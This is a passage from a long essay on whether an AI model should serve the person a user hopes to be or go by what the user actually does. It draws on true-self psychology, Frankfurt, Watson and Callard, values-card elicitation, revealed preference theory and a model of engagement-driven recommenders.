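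Addiction is another realistic case, since relatives often say that an addict is "not the same person." *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments, mostly about a 27-year-old called Jim. In the first, participants thought Jim had changed more as a person if he became addicted to drugs than if he recovered (74 against 65 on a 100-point scale). The second found no such difference. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with more participants, the difference was less than half as large relative to the spread of answers, and no longer statistically significant.

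The results became clearer once the stories described what happened to the person's character. A preregistered experiment used stories about five different people. Its 1,178 participants rated how far the person in the story had moved from his or her true self, with higher numbers meaning farther away.

| What the character did | Effect on character | Distance from true self |
|---|---|---|
| Started a recreational drug | Worse | 81 |
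| Stopped a recreational drug | Better | 27 |
| Started a medicine | Better | 38 |
| Stopped a medicine | Worse | 64 |

When a medicine had made the character more responsible and a more reliable friend, participants thought that stopping it took the character further from their true self. So people don't seem to think of the true self simply as the person without chemicals.

Earp and colleagues' last experiment bears on reflective endorsement. Harry Frankfurt's work suggests that a person's true self lies in the desires he identifies with. Most people identify with their better qualities, so his account and the good-true-self account usually predict the same judgments. The researchers separated the two accounts by having a medication turn Jim into a better or worse man, and by varying whether he had wanted the change. Participants placed him 59 points from his true self when he had wanted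 it and 74 when he had not. Whether he became good or bad mattered more. They placed him 55 points away when he became good and 81 when he became bad, and this difference accounted for three times as much of the variation in ratings as his wishes did.

People who read that a man sincerely wants to be a "bad boy" and becomes one therefore think he is moving away from his true self. They give his endorsement some weight, but less than their own moral judgment.

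When Strohminger and colleagues wrote their review, telling people outright that a particular person was bad deep down was the only method that had reliably stopped them from seeing a good true self. Even then, they believed it less firmly than they believed in a good true self when told nothing. The review also suggests, without data, that psychopaths may be a natural exception, seeming deeply flawed to everyone but themselves, and that depressed people may seem so only to themselves. Strohminger adds hated ethnic groups as another possible exception, although De Freitas and Cikara found that thinking about the true selves of people in such groups reduces hostility toward them.

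### When people feel most like themselves

The experiments so far mostly concern judgments about other people. The father can also judge himself, by noticing when he feels authentic. If feeling authentic came from acting the way one usually does, a shy man would feel most authentic when he was quiet.

Researchers tested this prediction in three studies by asking people, in the laboratory and in daily life, how they were acting and how authentic they felt. The prediction failed, because people felt more authentic when they were outgoing and agreeable, whatever their usual traits. A shy man would thus tend to feel more like himself when he acted out of character, at least if he did so in an appealing way.

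The moral quality of behavior, or at least its pleasantness, also seems to affect how authentic it feels. In *Self-perceived Authenticity is Contaminated by the Valence of One's Behavior* (2016), Jongman-Sereno and Leary had participants name a good or bad characteristic of their own and judge how authentic they had been when they showed it. In a second study, participants imagined doing good and bad things that they did or did not really want to do. In both studies, people's opinion of the behavior affected how authentic they judged it to be. This is a problem for anyone who treats the feeling of authenticity as a guide to the self, because a person's bad temper can be as much a part of them as their kindness.

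The feeling is also easy to shift. When Jongman-Sereno and Leary (2020) challenged people's reasons for feeling inauthentic, the participants felt more authentic, even though their past behavior had not changed.

The most direct comparison of the actual and ideal selves comes from Muping Gan and Serena Chen's research on relationships. *Feeling authentic in a relationship* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 70 percent of the people they asked expected being one's actual self to matter more for feeling authentic than being one's ideal self. Gan and Chen found the reverse in their surveys. People felt more authentic with a partner, friend or relative when they behaved in that relationship more like the person they hoped to be, even after the researchers accounted for satisfaction and commitment. Behaving like their actual self had no such link with authenticity.

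Gan and Chen also ran experiments. In one, described in *The Working Self-Concept and Authenticity* (Chen, 2024), participants spent several minutes thinking about how they were like or unlike either their actual or their ideal self when they were with someone close to them. Thinking about differences from the ideal self made them feel substantially less authentic, while thinking about differences from the actual self had little effect. The exercise may have worked partly through mood. Higgins had already shown that people with large gaps between their actual and ideal selves feel dejected after describing their ideals, and people who feel bad about themselves may report feeling less genuine.

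People can feel authentic for reasons other than acting well. Kifer and colleagues, whose work Chen also describes, found that participants asked to write about a time when they had power over someone felt more authentic than those asked to write about a time when someone had power over them. Having power over someone is not a moral achievement, but it lets people say what they think. People also see faults in their authentic selves. In one experiment, participants admitted to more negative traits in their authentic self than in the self they present to others, and did so faster.

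Even so, people expect being authentic to make them behave better. In *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values*, Kim, Christy and colleagues asked participants how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog in the head, hard. Answers ran from 1 (would do it for free) to 8 (would never do it for any amount). In the first experiment, students averaged 6.17 when they imagined trying to be authentic and 5.91 when they imagined thinking rationally. In another, adults averaged 5.93 when they imagined being authentic and 5.76 when they answered for what they would realistically do.

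These differences are small, and they appeared when the same participants answered under both instructions in turn. In two experiments where the researchers gave different instructions to different people, they found no difference. People may associate authenticity with virtue only when they can contrast it with something else. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do, so they cannot show that advice to be oneself makes people act more kindly.

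These findings and the research on relationships suggest that the true self is close to the ideal self of self-discrepancy theory. Strohminger and colleagues include "ideal self" among the names psychologists have used for the true self. But people hope to become their ideal self, as Higgins describes it, whereas they think they already are their true self. An ideal also need not be moral. Chen gives the example of someone who hopes to be an acclaimed author and feels particularly authentic while making progress on a manuscript.

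The difference in tense may explain how aspirations end up in descriptions of the present. If the father sees attentiveness as something he hopes to acquire, we would expect him to say that he wants to be more attentive. If he sees it as part of who he really is, temporarily hidden by the demands of work, he can say "I'm an attentive father" without feeling that he is exaggerating. Strohminger and colleagues review research finding that people generally see improvements in themselves and others as discoveries of something that was there all along. This fits Brenner and DeLamater's suggestion that people hear questions about what they did as questions about who they are, though nobody ran these experiments to explain survey answers.

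### Why people believe it

Psychologists have two main explanations for the belief in a good true self. One is motivated thinking, in which people believe in a hidden good self because it lets them think well of themselves despite evidence to the contrary. The other is psychological essentialism, the habit of assuming that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are.

Motivated thinking explains the findings on felt authenticity fairly well. If people like to see their good behavior as their own and disown the rest, good behavior should feel more authentic. Guenther (2023) and two co-authors go further and propose that thinking well of themselves makes people feel authentic, and that feeling authentic in turn makes them think better of themselves.

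Lee and Feldman found another sign of this belief when they asked participants directly to rate how good and how bad true selves are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Whose true self | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | 82.8 | 15.0 |
| The average person's | 71.8 | 27.2 |

Strohminger and colleagues claimed that people judge their own true selves and those of others alike, and they regarded this as one of the main differences between the true self and the self in general. That claim now needs qualifying, because people think that others are good deep down but that they themselves are better. The size of the gap may partly reflect the method, since the same participants rated both themselves and "the average person," which invites comparison.

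The average person's score of 71.8 is harder to explain as self-flattery. Two of Strohminger's critics had suggested that the belief protects people's reputations or reflects general overconfidence about themselves. She replied that neither would lead people to think well of strangers. Kim, Christy and colleagues tested this by asking how a typical person would respond to their list of immoral acts. Participants thought that this person, too, would demand more money to commit the acts when being authentic (6.13) than when being rational (5.70) or under ordinary circumstances (5.45). The effect was larger than when participants answered for themselves.

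Motivated thinking could still explain the belief for most people, since believing in other people's goodness is plausibly also comforting. But this explanation does not fit the misanthropes, who expected reformed characters to relapse and seem to have given up that comfort already.

Essentialism better explains why the belief is so widespread. Children start thinking in terms of essences early, and this thinking takes similar forms in different cultures. De Freitas and colleagues cite research showing that when people assign a trait to someone's true self, they also tend to see it as unchangeable and as coming from within, which is how they think about essences generally. People also see good essences in things that have no self. When participants read about a nation with some morally good laws and some bad ones, they tended to say that the good laws reflected the nation's essence. Researchers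 have found a similar tendency with universities, bands and scientific papers, and a wish to protect one's self-esteem is unlikely to explain why people see the essence of a scientific paper as good.

But essentialism alone explains only why people believe in something deep down. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why people think this essence consists of moral traits, or why they think it is good. They suggest that moral traits may seem essential because they matter so much when people deal with one another. People might believe the essence is good because they tend to see purposes everywhere, and so think human beings are for being good in roughly the way that knives are for cutting. They present this as a possibility for future research.

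People often make an exception for groups they dislike, such as immigrants from a particular region. They attribute a bad essence to the group but good essences to its individual members. An explanation based only on essences would not predict this difference.

Essentialism therefore better explains why people extend the belief to strangers, while self-flattery probably explains why they rate themselves higher. The father's claim to be attentive deep down need not be a boast, since he would probably say something similar about a neighbor who neglected his children, even one he disliked. For the same reason, his assistant can learn little from the claim about how he differs from his neighbor. The claim is better evidence of what he thinks a good father is, because people attribute to the true self whatever they themselves consider good.

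## The case for serving the person someone wants to be

Even if the father's remark mostly shows what he thinks a good father is, that may be what an assistant most needs to know about him. One philosophical tradition holds that people's standards express who they are better than their habits do. Its defenders start from the fact that people side with some of their desires against others, and conclude that a helper should side with the same desires. This argument does not depend on people having a good self deep down.

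### Taking sides among one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt gave this view its best-known form in a 1971 essay, which appears in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). He separated first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel his patients' craving for a drug, so as to understand them, but has no wish to take it. Usually, though, people want a particular desire to move them to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he thought that having such volitions makes someone a person.

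Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to stop, but always fails. The "wanton" addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Their records of drug use would look the same, but only the unwilling addict would thank a helper who hid the drug. In Frankfurt's terms, he has made the desire to abstain "more truly his own" and withdrawn from the desire to take the drug, so he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will.

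Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the father wants to watch videos and also wants not to be moved by that desire, his two desires conflict, and it is unclear why the second is more his own. Frankfurt had foreseen that someone could keep asking about third-order and fourth-order desires, and answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire.

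Watson distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees nothing good in doing so and gives the desire no weight when he considers what to do. In other cases people value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. The father may think an hour of videos is worth something after a long day but still value it much less than an hour with a novel.

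For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims they would describe "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good and defensible life. People can reject any one of these values, but only by relying on others. Someone who rejected all of them at once would have no point of view left from which to judge anything. Watson also noticed that some desires affect a person's judgment while the desires last. At midnight the father may sincerely think one more video is worthwhile, although he thought otherwise at dinner and will again at breakfast.

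Charles Taylor argued that many of these judgments are about the quality of a desire, not its strength. A man who overeats may put down the cake because it raises his cholesterol, trading one satisfaction for others. Or he may find it degrading that his appetite controls him, and want to be someone whose appetites follow his higher aspirations. In the second case he judges the desire unworthy, however strong it is. The amount of cake he eats would not reveal which reason he has.

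### People who do not have the value yet

Frankfurt and Watson mostly describe people who already know what they care about. Their accounts are harder to apply to people who are still learning to care about something. Frankfurt held that nobody can want a desire to govern his actions unless he already has that desire. That seems wrong for someone who doesn't love music yet but wants a love of music to guide how she spends her evenings.

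The philosopher Agnes Callard wrote *Aspiration* (2018) about such people. One of her examples, described in The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book, is a student in a music appreciation class who struggles to stay awake. Her reason for listening is puzzling because she cannot yet hear the music's value. Callard's earlier essay, *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), proposes that such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, meaning that she pursues the value while aware that her grasp of it is defective and needs to improve. She may bribe herself to sit through a symphony, but she would refuse the bribe if it didn't bring her closer to enjoying symphonies for their own sake.

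This kind of change is slow. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* gives Callard's example of people who decide to become parents. They imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and watch other people's children, on and off. The decision is only one step in a longer process.

If Callard is right, what an aspirant does on a given evening is poor evidence of what she is committed to. A log would show the music student putting on a symphony and falling asleep, and it would show the same for someone bored by music. Her behavior over several months, and the trouble she goes to, would be better evidence. What she says is also limited evidence, because people describe a value badly when they have only half grasped it. If the father is in her position with long books, he may be sincere even if he gives a thin answer when asked what is so good about them.

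Callard's account also gives others a reason to help. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own ideas of what is valuable fall short. They need parents, teachers and coaches, and an assistant might help in some of the same ways.

### AI proposals on this side

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to superintelligent AI. He proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had matured further together, and "were more the people we wished we were."

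The last condition covers people who want things they would rather not want. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve, believing that he is protecting others when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve would not help Fred, even apart from the harm to Steve. He calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane," and wants the AI to serve both. The AI would also ignore any desire that a person did not want it to consider, which is close to Frankfurt's test.

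Yudkowsky limited how far anyone should take this. He called an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium-distance if they would agree only after long education and argument, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He thought people should act only on short-distance extrapolations of their friends, because they predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. Even for a superintelligence, he wanted much stronger grounds for steering people toward something particular than for stopping something they would regret.

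More recent proposals concern existing software. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether an AI system aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) objects that machine learning usually treats revealed preferences as what people truly want, which makes addiction impossible by definition. He proposes that systems support people in pursuing their own growth. To illustrate the problem, he simulated an agent that searches a grid for ways to meet its needs. Some sources of "belonging" on the grid strongly attract the agent but satisfy it slowly, much as a social media feed might attract a lonely person, and they can keep it engaged while its needs go unmet. But Lehman programmed both the needs and these attractions, so the simulation explains his argument without testing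 it on anyone. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment with news articles is a more direct test.

### How an interview becomes a values card

To serve people's values, a system must first find out what those values are. With support from OpenAI, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed a method for this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Following Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

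The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three hard questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. In one, a parent asks what to do about a 10-year-old son who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. It had several kinds of question to draw on:

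1. It usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when making choices of this kind.
2. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
3. If that didn't work, it could ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value.
4. If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone the participant admires, and what that person would pay attention to.

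The chatbot then checked that the answers mattered to the participant for their own sake and turned them into a "values card," which the participant could edit. One card from the parenting question, "Igniting Curiosity," lists what ChatGPT should look for: moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user toward their passions. This is much more specific than a word like "education." The process took about 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

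Cards alone do not settle which value should take priority when two conflict. The researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who move from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in the story had become wiser. They defined value A as wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it against something else. Participants thought curiosity was wiser than discipline for motivating a child, because both are meant to produce a sense of achievement and curiosity does so more effectively. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which is a different kind of good.

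Each majority judgment of this kind became an arrow from one card to another, and the cards and arrows together form a "moral graph." This study's graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the leading value for a context with PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. A card ranks higher when arrows point to it, and higher still when those arrows come from highly ranked cards. If some participants judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, both judgments raise D's rank.

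About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even when others had judged a different value wiser. Three quarters respected the other participants more afterward. People who started with political slogans were as likely as anyone else to say that the result expressed what they cared about.

These figures show that people approve of their cards, but not that they live by them. People tend to see whatever they consider good as part of who they really are, so a well-written card about something good may feel like theirs even if it doesn't guide their choices. When participants in the study picked out values that would be wise for their chosen question, they selected 38.2 percent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 percent of those written for the other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues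 take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are general enough for people to approve of them almost anywhere.

### Whether questions about past choices filter out ideals

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because people learn what to pay attention to only by regularly living by a value. They have a point, since a man who has never comforted an upset child will struggle to say what he would look for. But the same requirement puts Callard's music student at a disadvantage, because she can say little about the value she is still working hard to acquire.

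Participants' answers in the interview can also include their ideals. Asking about someone the participant admires comes close to asking for an ideal directly. The opening question is about how ChatGPT should advise a stranger, and people may recommend standards they do not meet. The researchers had no way to check the stories participants told about themselves.

The one full transcript published shows how this can happen. A woman began by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision of her own, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and would now do well "if I remember to look to the bible for guidance." The chatbot replied that she consults religious texts, describing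 something she hoped to do as a habit, and her card was called "Religious Adherence."

On Taylor's view of moral learning, this is a success. She looked back on a choice, saw what she had missed, and stated what she now cares about. But the card would mislead anyone who wants to know how she makes decisions, because the only decision she described went the other way. The method seems to filter out slogans and merely practical aims, but not sincere ideals. To find out how often such ideals get through, researchers would have to compare people's cards with their later choices. Klingefjord and colleagues checked the cards only against participants' own opinions of them.

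Later work has not closed this gap. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes observing people in role-playing games, partly to avoid relying on their self-knowledge, but players can also act as the people they would like to be. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a chatbot inferred people's values from casual conversation. In a blind comparison, 75 percent of participants thought a chart based on their survey answers represented them better than one based on the chatbot's inferences, but this judgment also depended on what they believed about themselves.

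The inventors of values cards have since developed the theory further in *Full-Stack Alignment*, where Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value." These would separate people's values from the addictions, fads and social pressure that also shape a list of their preferences. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

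### Vain, unrealistic and borrowed ideals

Not every ideal deserves help. The father may want to read long books so that his colleagues will admire him. Frankfurt's account cannot exclude this ideal, since he allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously and on any basis. Watson's account can exclude it if the father would be embarrassed to defend the ambition in a cool moment. The values card can too, because reading to win admiration is merely instrumental. More self-knowledge might also lead him to drop the ideal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* imagines someone who campaigns against green shoes, apparently out of goodness, and changes his mind when he sees how much bitterness he feels toward the people who wear them. Serving someone's ideals properly may therefore include helping him drop one. An assistant cannot observe the father's emotions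 directly, however, and would have to rely on his own account of them.

An ideal may also be out of reach. Higgins's experiments suggest that reminding people of standards they fall far short of makes them dejected. Defenders can reply that a helper should serve what the person values in the ideal, as far as their life allows. Ten pages a night, or an audiobook on the way to work, would give the father some of what he wants from long books. This reply works less well for all-or-nothing ideals, such as becoming a concert pianist at fifty.

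Borrowed ideals are a more serious problem. Watson held that not everything people absorb from their upbringing is a value. A man may recoil from divorce because he learned to think it wicked, although he now sees no justification for staying married. Watson's test is whether the man would defend the standard today. But an upbringing can also shape what people are willing to defend. Huckleberry Finn sincerely believes that he ought to turn in an escaped slave, and his impulse to help the man is better than his principles. In his introduction to the collection, Watson concedes that neither Frankfurt's account nor his own deals with people whose society has conditioned them to endorse their own desires, as in *Brave New World*. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* adds that Watson gives no reason to believe that people evaluate themselves correctly.

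Callard's work suggests a partial answer. Everyone gets their values from somewhere, and the music student would hardly be better off if she had invented hers without a teacher. The father may have learned his respect for long books from his mother, and he may still make it his own. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects what the person sees as an error or omission in the old one. That would help someone outgrow a borrowed ideal once he noticed what was wrong with it, but not someone whose upbringing had taught him not to notice.

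### Ideals that nobody acts on

A critic may also say that the father cannot really value reading if he never reads. Watson partly agrees, since he thinks that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against their holding it. But being inclined to act on a value is enough, even if the person never succeeds. The unwilling addict fails every time he tries to stop, but his continued attempts show that he wants to.

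Callard's aspirants also do something about their ideals. The music student enrolled in a class and fights to stay awake in it. So people on this side of the debate can look for signs of effort in what someone does. The father started a novel in March, and he may also have set a bedtime alarm, or deleted a video app and reinstalled it a week later. A man who has praised reading for ten years without opening a book or regretting it has a much weaker claim to be an aspirant.

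Neither philosopher says how much effort is enough, and a determined defender could find a sign of commitment in almost anyone's life. Some people also care deeply about something but are too exhausted or depressed to try. These are reasons to treat effort as evidence that someone holds an ideal, without requiring it.

### What the assistant should do for the father

On this view, the assistant should put the father's standards ahead of his habits, after finding out what those standards are. It should ask on a quiet Sunday rather than when he is tired and halfway through a video. It could use the values card method and ask about a recent evening he was glad of, and what he was paying attention to. He might answer that he noticed his daughter wanted to talk and put his phone away. The assistant would then better understand what he means by "attentive," and could hold his work messages while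 the children are awake.

It should also ask why he works late before treating that as a lapse. At ten o'clock it should offer him the novel and not queue the videos.

He may say that he just wants to watch videos tonight. Watson's point about desires that color judgment is a reason for the assistant to remind him of what he said on Sunday. Yudkowsky's rule for friends is a reason to remind him only once and then play the videos. If he turns down the novel every night for two months and feels no regret, the assistant should, by Watson's test, start to doubt that he values reading long books.

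## The case for going by what people do

If two months of turning down novels can show that the father does not value long books, then what he does can already outweigh what he says to some extent. Many economists would give his behavior much more weight. They would say that his choice on the first night already showed what he wanted, and that his praise of reading was never much of a guide.

Part of their case is that choices show what people value because choosing one thing means giving up another. The father can praise long books without giving anything up, and may win some admiration by it, but to read one he has to give up an evening of videos or leave a spreadsheet unfinished. This argument is weaker for choices like letting the next video play. He gives up almost nothing at the time, so by the same reasoning that choice shows little about what he values.

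What people do also shows trade-offs that their statements leave out. Most people would say they value their family, their health and a decent income, but they differ in which they choose when an evening has room for only one. If a man turns down a promotion that involves constant travel, we get some idea of how much work he would sacrifice to be an attentive father, which we couldn't get from hearing him say he values being one.

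The last argument is that an assistant that goes by the father's choices doesn't have to decide what kind of man he ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that paternalism is hard to avoid when other people select which of someone's preferences count toward his welfare. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what someone would prefer after ideal deliberation. People tend to see their own values in other people's true selves, which makes paternalism even harder to avoid.

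### What revealed preference assumes

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases. In its simplest version, an observer who sees someone choose X when Y was available concludes that the person finds X at least as good as Y. To build a ranking from many such choices, the observer needs them to be consistent. The usual requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks X but not Y from one set never picks Y but not X from another set that contains both.

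Sensible people break this rule. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. He could have stayed for tea both times, but the offer of cocaine presumably changed his view of the evening. Another example is Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange.

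An economist can keep the rule by describing the options in more detail, so that "an apple" and "the last piece of fruit" count as different things. But then the observer has to know how Erna sees the apple. The observer also has to know what people believe about their options. If the father opens a video app expecting to watch for ten minutes and watches for two hours, he has chosen only ten minutes of videos over a chapter of his novel.

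Critics conclude that nobody can infer preferences from behavior alone. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such arguments show only that the theory must allow mental states a limited role. That concession may satisfy an economist who wants to predict demand, but it is harder for an assistant's designer to accept, because the easiest way to find out what the father expected is to ask him.

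Recommender systems usually rely on two stronger assumptions, which *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes and rejects. The first is that each user has a single utility function, which measures the benefit of every option. The second is that each user always picks the option with the highest utility. If both were true, two hours of videos would have been the best use of the father's evening.

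A preference that explains someone's choices may also have little to do with his own welfare, because people sometimes act for others or out of commitment to a tradition or a moral ideal. The father's late nights may help an assistant predict that he will work late tomorrow, but they don't show that working late is good for him.

### An experiment with choices and prompts

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which helps an AI agent act for people more accurately, their past choices or their written instructions. They recruited American adults online and had each choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Some pairs were easy to decide between, and others were hard.

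Six of the pairs were tests for well-known inconsistencies. For example, someone may choose a guaranteed prize over an 80 percent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules this out because the second choice is the same as the first with both chances divided by four.

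Participants then wrote a prompt describing how they choose between lotteries. They could look back at their choices, and had to spend at least a minute on the task. Finally, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new, similar pairs. The researchers gave the first 13 choices to one AI agent and the prompt to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and counted how many of the new choices each predicted correctly. Participants had good reason to write clearly, since a lottery an agent picked for them might determine their bonus.

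Ellis and Huang kept 267 of the 296 people who finished. They excluded six whose prompts were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into their prompts.

| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the participant's 13 choices | 73% |
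| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent given a participant's earlier choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones, while an agent given a prompt predicted 71 percent. Choices did better than prompts on every type of question. The difference is small, but an agent that knew nothing about the participant already predicted 65 percent, so choices added nine points and prompts only six. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the close calls or the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. A conventional economic model, fitted to each person's first 13 choices, did about as well as the agent given choices, predicting 75 percent of the new ones.

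The prompts did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' own only 239, and an agent with Claude's prompts did about as well as one with the choices themselves. Words can therefore carry the information, even if many people struggle to supply it. (When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and made the predictions, they worked no better than the participants' own.)

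This result supports the argument that conduct shows what people leave out of their statements. It gives much weaker support to the argument that statements are unreliable because people can make them without consequence, since participants had money at stake in their prompts and no obvious reason to flatter themselves.

Choices predicted more accurately than prompts for 46 percent of participants, prompts predicted more accurately for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Among people who showed none of the inconsistencies, the two did not differ significantly. Each further inconsistency lowered the accuracy of prompts by about four points and that of choices by less than three. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still affect what they choose.

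Participants also chose which kind of information an agent should use on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. A developer who asked the father whether to trust his words or his record might get a confident but wrong answer.

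AI models also differ in how they handle conflicts between a user's choices and the user's prompt. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. A developer's choice of model may therefore affect how much weight a user's words get.

The experiment cannot settle what an assistant should serve, because Ellis and Huang scored both agents against participants' later choices. By that measure, an agent given the father's viewing history would beat one given his remark about long books, because it would better predict what he does the next midnight, even if he regretted every video. Lotteries also involve little conflict between ideals and conduct, since few people have an ideal self who takes more gambles. Ellis and Huang leave such conflicts to future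 research and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when they occur.

### How engagement can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it somewhere else. The paper presents a mathematical model in which a platform makes the host's mistake even though its only aim is to benefit its users.

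In the model, a user consumes items such as videos one after another, and two systems share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective and considers the whole session. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it does not, system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
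- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness."

A session has two phases. At first system 2 still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may keep going. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives:

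Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does not do so if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.9. System 2 then wants ten items on average and gains 10 from them. Now suppose the platform makes its videos more moreish without making them better.

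| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above 10/11 (about 0.91) | 0 | 0 |

Sessions almost double in length while the benefit nearly vanishes. Then the user quits "cold turkey", which would confuse a platform's operators if they had taken each increase in session length as a sign of success. When only moreishness changes, as here, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

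A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot detect this, because a session of 14 items could also come from content that holds system 2's interest for longer. If p were 0 and q about 0.93, system 2 would want all 14 items and gain 14 from them instead of 6.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement is sometimes a good guide to benefit. When more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. But engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered a short one.

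Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, and they count items that appeal only to system 1 as pure loss. If a tired man's enjoyment of a silly video were worth something, those items would have some value, and the benefit would fall more slowly.

### Why choices may lack authority

Gabriel objects that an AI system could not work out what it ought to do even from a perfect record of someone's preferences. He regards satisfying revealed preferences as at best a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, and raises three problems. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or neglect of the future. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may no longer want much.

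Only the first problem clearly favors ideals over conduct. A father can sincerely hope to control whom his daughter marries, and someone who has learned to expect little may hope for little too. Gabriel says that adding people's expressed intentions would not correct for this adaptation. The other problems are reasons to limit what an assistant will do for anyone, whether it goes by their words or their choices.

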